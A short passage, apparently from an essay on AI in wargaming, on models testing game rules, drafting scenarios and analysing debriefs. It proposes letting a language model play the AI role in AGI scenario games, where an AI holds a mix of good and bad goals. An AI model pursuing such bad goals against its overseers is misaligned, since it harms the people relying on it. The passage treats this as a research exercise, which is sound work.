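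Models are more useful when people don't treat them as substitutes for leaders. Before people play a game, models can play a draft of it a thousand times to find any rule that lets one side win every time. Panda and Reddie recommend using them to write scenarios, to help human players think through an opponent's likely responses, and to search debrief notes for patterns. League and Dawson argue that if governments come to rely on AI advisers in a crisis, organisers will also need to include those advisers in their games.

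A language model's behaviour is direct evidence about one role, the AI in an AGI game. In the AI Futures exercise, a human has to guess what an AI with a mixture of good and bad goals would do. Giving that role to a language model would at least show what one real AI does in that situation, though a far more capable successor might act differently.
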